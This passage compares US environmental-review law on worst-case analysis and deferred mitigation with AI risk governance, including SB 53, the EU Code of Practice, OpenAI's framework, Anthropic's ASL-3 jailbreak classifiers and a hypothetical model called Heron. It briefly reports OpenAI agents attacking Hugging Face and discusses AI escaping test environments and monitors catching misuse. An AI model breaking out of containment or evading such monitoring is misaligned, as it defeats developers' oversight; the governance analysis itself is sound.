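The Forest Service had decided to allow a resort for 8,200 skiers at a time on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. Mule deer wintered in the valley below. The state's game department estimated that more than 30,000 deer lived in the area most affected and feared that the herd might shrink by over half. The Forest Service estimated a 15% decline but stressed that this figure was uncertain because most of the harm would come from houses and shops that other people might build nearby. Smoke from the new houses' wood stoves would also pollute the valley. The county would have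 to adopt most of the remedies, such as zoning and limits on stoves, and the impact statement described its proposals as conceptual. The Ninth Circuit ordered a worst-case analysis for the deer and held that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm before it could issue the permit.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed both parts of the decision. The Court found that earlier cases had required agencies to describe possible harm despite uncertainty, but had never required them to use worst-case analysis. CEQ had therefore been free to change its method, and had given good reasons for doing so.

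The Court said that an impact statement must discuss safeguards in reasonable detail, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a harm could be cured at small public expense or, more seriously, only softened by vast spending. But the Act does not require an agency to complete or adopt a plan for those safeguards before it acts. The Court thought it would make little sense for the Forest Service to have to wait for a county to decide on its zoning. More fundamentally, the Act regulates how agencies decide, and in the Court's words it "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had considered the loss.

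The decision interprets one statute. The Court said that the 1978 rule may well have been a permissible way to apply the Act, so the case does not show that worst-case analysis is bad policy. Lawmakers writing rules for AI could choose either approach. The stakes at Sandy Butte were also lower than they may seem, because the developer could not start building until the Forest Service had done further environmental analysis and approved a detailed plan. A developer releasing an AI model may face no such further review.

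### Reopening the study when new information appears

Like the 1978 rule, the 1986 rule did not cover unknown risks. Masterman points out that it applied only to harms an agency had already identified. The law deals with unknown risks mainly through a separate duty to reopen the study when new information emerges. This duty can work even if nobody foresaw the harm, as long as someone notices it in time.

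The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), decided on the same day as the ski resort case. The Army Corps of Engineers was building the Elk Creek Dam in the basin of Oregon's Rogue River, which is famous for its fishing. The Corps had finished its impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. The supplement predicted that the dam would sometimes make the water cloudy enough to spoil the fishing but would not greatly reduce the number of fish. Opponents later produced a memorandum by two state biologists who expected more harm to fishing downstream, and a soil survey that might imply cloudier water. The dam was about one-third complete when the case reached the Court.

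The Act does not mention reopening a study, but the Court inferred a duty to do so from the Act's purpose, which is to stop agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it is too late. The justices thought it would be strange if an agency could ignore new evidence merely because it had already given its initial approval. An agency must therefore write a supplement if major federal action remains to be taken and new information shows that this action will significantly affect the environment in a way, or to an extent, that the agency has not already considered.

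An agency doesn't have to reopen the study for every new fact. If it did, it would always be waiting for updated information, which would be out of date by the time it decided. The Court also told judges to defer to the agency's experts on whether new information is significant, as long as the agency has really examined it. The Corps won because it had hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the study behind the biologists' memorandum.

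The history of the dams shows a better way to use new information. In the 1970s the Corps suspended work on Elk Creek at the request of Oregon's governor, so that it could first observe the effects of the nearly finished Lost Creek Dam. A 1979 study compared the computer model's predictions for Lost Creek with measurements taken once that dam was operating, and the Corps became more confident in the same model's predictions for Elk Creek. An AI developer can similarly release a model to a small group first and compare what happens with what the assessment predicted.

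The duty to reopen ends when the agency has nothing left to decide. If Heron runs on its maker's own servers, the company can still change, restrict or withdraw it, so new information could always affect a remaining decision. An engineer who noticed that two hundred utilities had nearly identical maintenance schedules could have warned the company before the dry week. If the company had published the model's weights, it could have done little with that warning except pass it on.

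### The law since 2025

In 2025 CEQ withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, including the 1986 rule. Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures. Government-wide regulations no longer require the four steps, although an individual agency may keep them.

The limit to foreseeable harm has survived because Congress wrote it into the Act in 2023. An impact statement must now cover a project's "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects. Congress did not include CEQ's explanation that the phrase covers unlikely catastrophes with credible scientific support, so whether it does is again open to argument.

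The Supreme Court also gave agencies more freedom to decide which effects to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of extra drilling or of refining the oil, since those were separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to agencies on such questions.

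Neither change brings back worst-case analysis, because the Court held in 1989 that the Act itself does not require it. Agencies probably still have a duty to reopen a study, since the Court based that duty mainly on the Act's purpose and cited CEQ's regulations only as support. But opponents will find it harder to persuade a judge that an agency should have done so.

### A template for other catastrophes

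In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) proposed using the 1986 wording, then still in force, well beyond environmental impact statements. Before American agencies issue a major regulation, they estimate its costs and benefits under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. Under the 2003 guidance, agencies were to present several plausible scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but the guidance did not explain how to construct the scenarios or use them. Farber feared that agencies would give little weight to possible catastrophes, such as new pandemics, climate tipping points and runaway AI, because they could not quantify them.

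He suggested CEQ's wording as a template because many agencies and courts already knew it. Using it would also make it easier for agencies that had to write both an impact statement and a cost-benefit analysis to fit the two together. He wanted to add references to specific methods for making decisions without reliable probabilities.

Farber finds α-maxmin the most attractive method. It is close to the Hurwicz rule described earlier, but it mixes the best and worst models of a situation instead of single outcomes. Farber imagines a decision for which one model gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another gives $10 billion, and nobody can say which is right. Leaving aside any extra dislike of risk, an official who gives the pessimistic model a weight of 0.3 would score the decision at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or $3.7 billion, and could compare this with the score of each alternative. The official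 has to choose the best plausible case, the worst case worth considering, and how pessimistic to be. Farber likes the method partly because politicians and the public can understand these choices, so the value judgements stay visible.

He also recommends Robust Decision Making, a technique from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run computer models on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well under most of them. They then search for the conditions under which those policies fail, revise the policies, and run the models again.

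These methods would partly answer the complaint that a worst case tells the decision-maker little, because they give the official a way to use the scenarios. They don't settle which scenarios to include. Adding a model with an expected harm of $100 billion to Farber's example would raise the score from $3.7 billion to $30.7 billion. The result would then depend heavily on CEQ's wording, under which the new model would count only if credible science supported it. Farber accepts that decision scientists have not agreed on a best method, and asks mainly that agencies explain which one they used and why.

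### The same limit in rules for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) limits the risks it covers in a similar way. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Act does not define "foreseeable" and has no equivalent of CEQ's sentence about unlikely catastrophes.

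OpenAI's May 2026 framework also covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. It gives similar figures, but counts only deaths and treats the figures as examples. For each model it approves, the company says it will record why the remaining risk is acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning might stop being valid. Listing these conditions is useful because the staff who monitor the model can then watch for them. But the list, like the definition, cannot include anything the company has not foreseen.

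SB 53 would not have covered Heron's water failure even if the company had predicted it, because the utilities' own staff took the pumps out of service, and the model neither attacked anything nor escaped anyone's control.

The European rules are broader. The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Under the Code, they must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI lists. They must also use a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and do some open-ended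 testing. If a company thought of a water supply failure, it could count as a harm to public safety under these rules.

The Code also requires a safety margin when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose Heron's makers will not accept a model that can complete more than 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and Heron completes 40%. If users of earlier models eventually scored 15 points higher with them than the testers did, the company should accept a measured score of only 35% or less, so Heron's score is too high. OpenAI considers its practice of treating a threshold as crossed to be one kind of safety margin.

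A margin works when the assessor has measured something and has some idea of how wrong the measurement could be. It is less clear whether a margin can also allow for unknown risks. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Farber quotes, argues that climate policy should include a kind of insurance premium against tipping points, including undiscovered ones, though he admits that it is hard to say how large it should be. A developer could likewise be more cautious than its measurements require, but a wider margin on Heron's cyber score would not have protected the towns' water.

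European rules also have a counterpart to the duty in *Marsh*. As OpenAI describes its obligations, it must reassess a model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", for example by a serious incident or further training. For its most capable models, it also checks every six months whether an update is necessary, and it can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. That exception might have been a problem for Heron, because its capabilities stayed the same while more utilities came to rely on it. The general duty to reassess could still have applied, but only after the company had some reason to suspect that the way people were using the model had become dangerous.

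### When the evidence comes after the harm

Critics of the foreseeability limit argue that credible evidence of a new technology's risks may not exist until somebody has been hurt. On 24 March 1989, while the Supreme Court was preparing its opinion in the ski resort case, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of oil. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* calls the timing ironic and notes that the spill overwhelmed the efforts to contain it. But the spill is a better argument for preparing properly for known disasters than for analysing risks without evidence, because tanker accidents were a familiar, well-documented danger that the 1986 rule would not have let anyone dismiss as conjecture.

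The objection is stronger where nothing similar has happened before. Defenders of the limit can reply that the 1986 rule never required a past accident. It accepted "theoretical approaches" as well as research methods, and it required agencies to report responsible minority views. Climate science shows that risks without precedent can be analysed. Farber describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research, discusses warming beyond its likely range and the possible collapse of Antarctic ice sheets. Nobody has observed either, and the panel says it can't give reliable probabilities for some of these events. It can still analyse them in a disciplined way because physics and the record of past climates limit what could happen.

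CEQ also replied that an official can act on the fact that evidence is thin. In the Federal Register, it pointed out that the official must weigh the drawbacks of going ahead without better information, and may delay the project until the information exists or cancel it. The rule limited what the analysis had to contain but let the official be as cautious as they liked.

Both replies are weaker for AI. Researchers have theories about how people might lose control of an advanced model, but nothing as settled as the physics behind climate models, and much of the analysis rests on expert judgement. Whether a scenario counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how much expert agreement is required. For years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people had discussed how an AI system might break out of an isolated test environment. A strict reader of the 1986 rule could still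 have called such an attack conjecture, while a more generous reader could have called it a theoretical prediction that deserved analysis. Under CEQ's rule, other agencies and the public could dispute that judgement in comments on the draft, and opponents could challenge it in court, whereas an AI developer mostly makes the judgement alone, about its own product.

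## The case for approving now and settling the safeguards later

Deferred mitigation means approving a project now and working out later how to reduce its harm. An assessor can know that a project will do harm without knowing the best way to prevent it. For example, a city planning a convention centre can be sure that visitors will need somewhere to park, years before it can tell whether a garage, a shuttle bus or a limit on weekday events would work best.

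Federal agencies in the United States have wide freedom to approve a project before settling its safeguards, because the Supreme Court held in the ski resort case that they need not adopt a mitigation plan. The California Environmental Quality Act is stricter and requires public agencies to adopt feasible measures that substantially reduce a project's significant harms. The state's courts have therefore had to decide how much of a safeguard an agency can settle after approval.

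### Why some safeguards have to wait

Some details of the safeguards depend on information that doesn't exist yet. Before releasing Heron, its makers could write software that flags suspicious requests. But they can only guess how suspicious a request should be before the software blocks it, because they haven't seen how often nurses, students and security staff ask similar questions for good reasons.

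An early choice can also lock in a worse safeguard. Suppose the makers commit before release to blocking any request that contains one of 500 forbidden terms. A month later they find that criminals avoid the terms, and that looking for patterns across several conversations catches twice as many criminals as the list does. If the approval depends on the list, the makers have to keep maintaining it or reopen the approval.

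The California Supreme Court allowed for this problem in *Sierra Club v. County of Fresno* (2018), which concerned a planned community of about 2,500 homes. The county had listed measures against air pollution but let the developer substitute equally good or better ones as technology improved. The court held that this did not improperly defer the safeguards. It still ruled against the county because the impact report had not adequately explained how the pollution would affect people's health.

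Waiting also has a drawback. In an earlier case, the same court warned that the later a review begins, the more "bureaucratic and financial momentum" the project has behind it, and the stronger the incentive to ignore problems. The court added that this can be worse when an agency reviews its own project. An AI developer deciding whether to release its own model is in the same position.

### The California test

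The state's guidelines on the Act set out when an agency may postpone the details of a safeguard, in section 15126.4(a)(1)(B). The California Natural Resources Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons for Regulatory Action* (2018) explains the current version. The guidelines used to say that agencies "should" not put off identifying safeguards, and since 2018 they have said "shall". An agency can leave the details until after approval only if it was impractical or infeasible to include them earlier, and only if it does three things:

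1. It commits itself to the mitigation.
2. It adopts specific performance standards, meaning stated results that the later safeguard must achieve.
3. It identifies the types of action that could achieve them.

The commitment stops the agency from dropping the safeguard once the project is under way. The performance standard lets others judge whether the eventual plan is good enough, and the list of actions gives them some reason to believe the standard can be met. The California Natural Resources Agency said the amendment added no new requirements, because courts had already worked out these conditions case by case.

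One of the cases was the California Court of Appeal's *Sacramento Old City Assn. v. City Council* (1991). Sacramento wanted to expand its convention centre, and developers wanted to build office towers nearby. The city calculated that if every hall in the centre was in use at 2 p.m. on a weekday, cars would fill every parking space within three blocks and another 2,621 would have nowhere to park. It approved the expansion without choosing a remedy, but listed seven possible ones, including smaller weekday events, shuttles from outlying car parks and new garages. The goal was to keep parking in the area below 90% full on weekday afternoons. The city also committed to writing a transport plan and paid for a study of downtown traffic. The court upheld the approval.

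The city had said it could reserve spaces in planned garages for convention visitors, but a dissenting judge in the California Court of Appeal called this "uncorroborated opinion". The objection is good in principle, because a list of possible remedies is worth little without evidence that they would work.

Opponents of the expansion also argued that the remedies could themselves do harm, because a new garage would affect the streets around it. The court thought such effects were too speculative to study until the city had chosen a remedy. So when a safeguard is postponed, nobody examines its side effects before the project goes ahead. For example, a developer that promises to watch for misuse after release may have to inspect a great many private conversations.

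The court quoted a legal guide to the Act that distinguishes two cases. If an agency knows that a safeguard is feasible and lacks only the details, it can count its commitment as evidence that the harm will be reduced, provided that the project can't proceed until a plan meets the standard. If nobody can yet say what would work, the agency should still commit itself to whatever it can eventually devise, but treat the harm as significant when it makes the decision.

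This would change the calculation for Heron. In the earlier table of costs, release with safeguards was the best choice at a 10% chance of danger. If nobody knows whether the safeguards will work, the company should use the expected loss for release without them, which equals the expected loss for waiting a year.

The California Court of Appeal's *Friends of Oroville v. City of Oroville* (2013) gives an example of a good performance standard. The city of Oroville had approved a Walmart of nearly 200,000 square feet, which would cover almost 21 more acres with surfaces that rain can't soak through, and left two plans for later. Before grading the land, Walmart had to submit a drainage plan under which water would run off the site no faster than before the store was built. Before getting its building permits, Walmart had to submit a plan to keep polluted water on the site, including eleven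 measures that the city had already specified and that were widely used elsewhere. The court upheld both postponements. Anyone could check the drainage plan against flood information from before construction, and Walmart could not start work until the city had approved that plan.

A traffic dispute in the same case shows how a postponed duty can lapse. Walmart had to pay towards road improvements, but the city was still updating the programme that would list them. Walmart took this to mean that it would owe its share only if the city finished the update before issuing the building permits. The court rejected that reading and ordered confirmation that Walmart would pay all the fees on the city's latest schedule. Because the updated programme didn't exist yet, the city could not count the payments as reducing the harm from traffic, and had rightly recorded that harm as significant.

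Kern County was less successful when it adopted an ordinance to speed up permits for new oil and gas wells. In *King and Gardiner Farms, LLC v. County of Kern* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that the county had improperly postponed its measures to protect water supplies, either by not formulating them or by delaying their use. The county had formally declared that the project's benefits outweighed the harm that would remain, but the court held that this did not excuse the failures, because the county had not disclosed enough about the measures. Under this ruling, officials can still accept a harm, but only if they have been told what the safeguards would do about it.

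### Postponing the study instead of the safeguard

Sacramento knew roughly how many cars would need parking and postponed only the remedy. Courts have been much less willing to let an agency postpone studying the harm itself, which would mean granting approval before anyone knows what is being approved.

The leading example is the California Court of Appeal's *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988). A developer wanted to build a private sewage plant for a motel complex in Gualala and spray the treated water over a wooded hillside above other properties. The county declared that the project would have no significant effect on the environment, so it did not have to write a full impact report. It approved the plant on condition that the developer later commission two studies of the effects on soil, groundwater and flooding, and adopt the safeguards that the second one recommended. The permit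 even specified the first study's result by requiring one "which concludes" that neighbouring sewage systems and water would not suffer.

The court ruled against the county for three main reasons. First, a study done after approval has less influence on the decision and can become a justification for what the agency has already done. Second, the county had given the developer its duty to investigate, with only county staff to check the work. Third, the public and other agencies would have had no chance to review the studies, whereas they could have reviewed an impact report.

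The evidence the county did have was worrying. The developer's engineer had calculated that the hillside would receive 73% of the water that its vegetation and the air could take up. He assumed that the plant would spray 0.16 inches a day, but the firm designing the plant estimated about 0.33 inches, which would give the hillside about 150% of what it could take up. The court said that if the matter was inherently uncertain, the design should include fallback measures that allowed for the error in the calculations.

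The court did accept some promises about the future. The permit required the plant to meet air and water quality standards, and the county had good reason to expect it would. The permit also required an approved plan for disposing of sludge, but such a requirement is not worth much if nobody knows how to meet it. The plant could hold only 3,900 gallons of sludge, and no county disposal site could take it.

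Two other cases show the same difference. CP&DR, a California planning publication, describes a court ruling that let a county approve a project before settling the final design of a stream channel, because the county had a reasonable basis to assume that the structures in the stream would work. Opponents had compared this to a 1996 case that Stanislaus County lost, in which it had approved a resort and 5,000 homes before analysing where their water would come from. Stanislaus County had postponed finding out how serious the problem was, whereas the county in the stream case had postponed only part of the solution.

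But courts do not require every study that opponents ask for. The California Court of Appeal's *Citizens Advocating for Roblar Rural Quality v. County of Sonoma* (2014) concerned a quarry next to an abandoned landfill. Opponents feared that digging would draw contaminated water out of the landfill, and they wanted the county to test the landfill's waste. The county refused. One official said that a full study would cost $700,000 and that "you never know what you were going to get with that". A trial court ruled against the county, partly because nobody had done the tests.

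The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It said the question was what might escape from the landfill because of the quarry, not what the landfill contained. The county had plenty of evidence on that. It had more than a decade of data from monitoring wells, and a computer model in which water from the landfill flowed away from the quarry. Consultants had also calculated a worst case in which the water did reach the quarry, and found that it would still meet drinking water standards. The quarry's owner had agreed to capture all the water on the site and treat it if necessary, after the regional water regulator said it was "not convinced" by the first plan.

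The decision is unpublished, so other California courts can't treat it as precedent, but its reasoning is helpful. A safeguard can make a missing study less important if it blocks the route to the harm and there is good evidence that it works. Heron's makers might refuse all detailed help with viruses to anyone whose identity and employer they have not checked. If they could show that people rarely get around the check, their inconclusive biology trial would matter less. Their evidence about the check would need to be as good as Sonoma County's evidence about the groundwater.

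The missing cyber test is more like the sewage plant case. The company could run the test in three weeks, so it can't claim that testing before release is impractical. If it runs the test after release, customers will already be using the model when the results arrive. Withdrawing the model would then be costly, so the company may be tempted to interpret the results generously.

### Two promises about Heron

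The California test applies to public agencies that carry out or approve projects affecting the environment. It does not bind AI developers, but it is still a good way to tell a serious promise from an empty one.

Suppose Heron's makers have done the cyber test and found that the model could help criminals. They might promise, "We will monitor Heron for criminal use after release and take appropriate action." This promise is inadequate. The company must monitor Heron, but "appropriate" leaves it free to do almost nothing about what it finds. No result would show that the monitoring had failed. The company also doesn't explain what action it might take, or why it couldn't have decided this before release.

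A better promise would have an outside team run 50 simulated attack campaigns through ordinary accounts each month. The company's monitoring would have to detect at least 45 of them within 24 hours and suspend the accounts. To meet this standard, the company would consider request filters, searches for patterns across accounts, and identity checks. Only 500 vetted customers could use Heron until the monitoring had met the standard for two months in a row.

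This promise would probably pass. The company has a reason to leave the details open, because it needs records of real use to tune the monitoring. It has set a standard that outsiders can check and named the tools it might use. The limit on customers works like Walmart's permits, since the company can't expand until it meets the standard.

A measurable standard can still be too weak. Suppose criminals would attempt 300 campaigns a year, each doing $2 million of damage if undetected, or $200,000 if the company stopped it within a day. Without monitoring, the damage would be $600 million. If the company stops 90% within a day, the 30 campaigns it misses do $60 million of damage and the other 270 do $54 million, for a total of $114 million. If society will tolerate at most $50 million, the standard is inadequate. Even stopping every campaign within a day would leave $60 million of damage, so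 the company would have to respond faster or prevent some of the attempts.

California courts have also considered whether a standard is strong enough. In a 2012 case about the city of Rialto, which the California Natural Resources Agency cites, a court allowed the measures to be deferred because they had specific criteria and were not so open-ended that the harm could remain significant.

### OpenAI's approach to manipulation

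OpenAI has postponed safeguards for manipulation, and its approach can be compared with the test. The company's governance framework covers harms such as influence operations (coordinated campaigns to change public opinion) and election interference. OpenAI prefers to handle many of these risks by monitoring after release. One passage of the framework says they "are best addressed" this way, and another says, more cautiously, that they "may be".

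There is a reasonable case that the details of some safeguards have to wait until after release. An influence operation may consist of thousands of ordinary messages from accounts that appear unconnected. Each message could be harmless by itself, so a tester who looks only at the model's answers would miss the operation. The company can see how the accounts behave together only after release. This doesn't apply to every kind of manipulation, however. Before release, a developer could at least study whether talking to the model changes people's opinions, even if specialists disagree about what the results mean.

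Besides monitoring, OpenAI's framework mentions automated detection, human review and investigations, and describes teams that respond to incidents. The company commits in general terms not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

OpenAI's framework sets no performance standard for manipulation. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it describes three tiers of capability, which give some idea of when a risk becomes more serious. It has no such tiers for manipulation, and no target for how many influence operations OpenAI's monitoring should find or how quickly. Without these, it is hard to say what level of manipulation would be unacceptable, or what would count as a failure of the monitoring. OpenAI may have internal targets, since it describes the framework as the public summary of its European safety framework, but outsiders can't hold it to targets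 they haven't seen.

A harder problem is that OpenAI would use monitoring both to guard against manipulation and to study the risk. The company says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks before release, but is still developing an approach for manipulation. It would therefore learn how serious that risk is partly by watching what happens, much as Mendocino County planned to learn where the water would go.

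OpenAI could reply that the county skipped studies it could have obtained, whereas nobody has a good test for manipulation. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't make the risk small. Under the approach in the Sacramento case, if nobody knows whether a safeguard will work, the decision-maker should treat the harm as significant and decide whether the benefits justify accepting it. OpenAI could say openly that it was doing this.

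It could also set a standard for the monitoring, even without a way to measure manipulation. For example, an outside team could run 20 harmless practice campaigns, each with 50 accounts, and the company could commit to finding 16 of them within a week. The exercise would show whether the company could find a real campaign, though not how many people that campaign would persuade.

### Standards for risks that nobody has named

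A performance standard must state the result a safeguard has to achieve, so somebody must first identify the harm. To prevent the water failure, Heron's makers could have promised that no more than 5% of a region's utilities would get schedules that took their pumps out of service in the same week. This promise would have been easy to check and probably easy to keep, but they could have made it only if they had already thought of the failure.

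The California guidelines state that "foreseeing the unforeseeable is not possible", but still require agencies to use their best efforts to find out and disclose all they reasonably can. The court quoted this passage in the Sacramento case.

A developer can instead set general standards for how it responds to surprises, such as how soon someone at the company should recognise a harm after its first signs appear. Finding a harm sooner is valuable even if the company doesn't know in advance what the harm will be. Suppose a harm costs $1 million in its first week and the weekly cost then doubles every week. If the company stops it after four weeks, the total is $15 million. If it takes eight weeks, the total is $255 million.

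Speed is difficult to test for unknown risks, because the company can't rehearse a harm that nobody has thought of. It can come close by having an outside team invent unfamiliar problems without telling the monitoring staff what to look for. It could also set broad alarms, such as one that alerts staff whenever more than 100 organisations of the same kind receive nearly identical plans from the model. That alarm could have caught the maintenance schedules before the dry week, but only if somebody had already realised that identical advice can be dangerous.

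The other general standard is the ability to withdraw a model. The company could promise that it can disable any function within an hour, or return every customer to an earlier model within a day, and could practise doing so twice a year. It would need to keep the earlier model available, because customers who depend on the new one could come to harm if it suddenly disappeared. For example, two hundred water utilities could be left without a maintenance plan. A company that has published the model's weights can't make this promise.

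OpenAI's framework includes some of what this approach requires. It lists several ways the company might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, user complaints, and reports from employees, regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate and contain the problem. But the framework has no time limit for detecting a harm or withdrawing a model.

Even if a company met strict limits of this kind, they would protect only against harms that develop slowly enough to interrupt. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, withdrawing the model the next day won't stop the pathogen from spreading.

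## The case for making the developer rule the danger out

A promise to act after release doesn't help if the harm can't be undone. For such harms, some people want missing information to count against the developer. A company that can't show that the danger is absent or under control would have to act as though the danger were real.

An inconclusive test shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose Heron's developer has a policy that requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises a novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points or more. Its small biology trial, with forty volunteers, put the effect anywhere between 15 points worse and 45 points better. If someone had to prove that Heron met the threshold, the developer could release it without the safeguards, because the true effect might be zero. But the developer would need the safeguards if it had to prove that Heron was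 below the threshold, because the true effect might be 45 points.

The burden of proof also affects how much the company wants to find out. A small, inconclusive trial suits the company well when critics must prove the danger, but a larger one can be worth running when the company must rule it out. A trial of about 350 people would narrow the range to roughly 10 points on either side of the estimate. If Heron's real effect was 5 points, a trial of that size would probably rule out an effect of 20 points, and the company could drop the extra safeguards.

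The weaker form of this view allows release as long as the developer treats the threshold as crossed and applies the stronger safeguards. The stricter form requires the developer to make a safety case before anything proceeds.

### If-then commitments and ambiguous tests

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a pattern that many company policies follow. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, or the developer delays the model until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must not be able to get that guidance from it easily. People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on what should happen if one does.

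A commitment in this form does not cover a model whose test results are ambiguous. Anthropic's policy closed this gap in 2025. Anthropic explained that it had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic put this into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. All its earlier models had used level 2 protections (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic theft. Level 3 (ASL-3) was meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and sophisticated thieves, though not governments. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy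 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below that threshold. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not the tests showed a need. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected the first version to need a good deal of correction.

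Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. This did not show that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4's help, but Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3. A second new model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less and did not come close to the threshold, so the rule gave different results for the two models.

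The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses in between, and generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Experts had told the company that someone trying to make a weapon would benefit mostly from repeated help over a long period, so it was less concerned about single facts such as the formula for sarin.

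Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring, rewards for outsiders who reported jailbreaks, and monitoring of public forums and black markets. It planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new jailbreak. It also had more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives staff a chance to notice.

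Anthropic applied the extra protections to Opus 4 provisionally. It went on testing the model and said it might return it to ASL-2 if the results showed that the baseline protections were enough. It explained that tests take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold, so a developer that waits for a firm answer may wait a long time. Anthropic could remove the extra protections if they proved unnecessary, but if it had released the model under ASL-2 and somebody had stolen the weights, it could not have got them back.

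Still, assuming that a model has crossed a threshold helps only to the extent that the safeguards work. Anthropic's testers and reward programme had already identified a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it found ways to fix. Anthropic itself also judged that the remaining protection was good enough.

### From ChatGPT agent to Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. The company may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

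In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg item from that December, reported that the company was assuming in its planning that its new models could pose a high risk. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution over cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

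On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which was still unfinished, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Because the Critical rules cover development, the judgement had immediate effects. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), all work involving Astra now required the strictest security. Staff had to monitor every use of the model with tools, a rule that had previously covered only training and tests. Much of the work stopped until the company could move it to more secure systems, and safety research moved first.

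On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to reach the threshold for stronger safeguards. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a model must show that it can find and exploit new security flaws and can plan and carry out novel attacks, both with little or no human help, to trigger these safeguards.

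If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding before it tightened security, it would have spent another 25 days training and testing a Critical model under weaker protections, only weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The precaution was clearly justified in this case, though a single case can't show how often it will be.

### What the weaker form requires

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed only if it has set one. OpenAI has no capability levels for manipulation, so it has no threshold to treat as crossed, however poor its evidence is. Heron's makers would have the same problem. They could assume their model had crossed the biology threshold because their policy sets one at 20 percentage points, but they have no threshold for manipulation and no test they could use to set one.

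The safeguard also has to be ready. Anthropic could release Opus 4 on schedule because it had started work on ASL-3 before it knew whether the model would need it. Its policy at the time required it to pause development if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not available. It has since loosened that commitment. OpenAI had not finished its Critical safeguards by 7 August, which is why so much work on Astra had to stop. If the safeguard is not ready, a developer that treats a threshold as crossed has to wait, just as it would under the stronger form.

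Finally, the developer must be confident that the model has not reached the next threshold up. Anthropic had to establish that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 before it could rely on ASL-3. ASL-3 security is designed to stop thieves who do not work for a government, so it might fail if a model were dangerous enough for governments to want to steal it. The developer can therefore skip a firm measurement at one threshold only if its tests can rule out the next.

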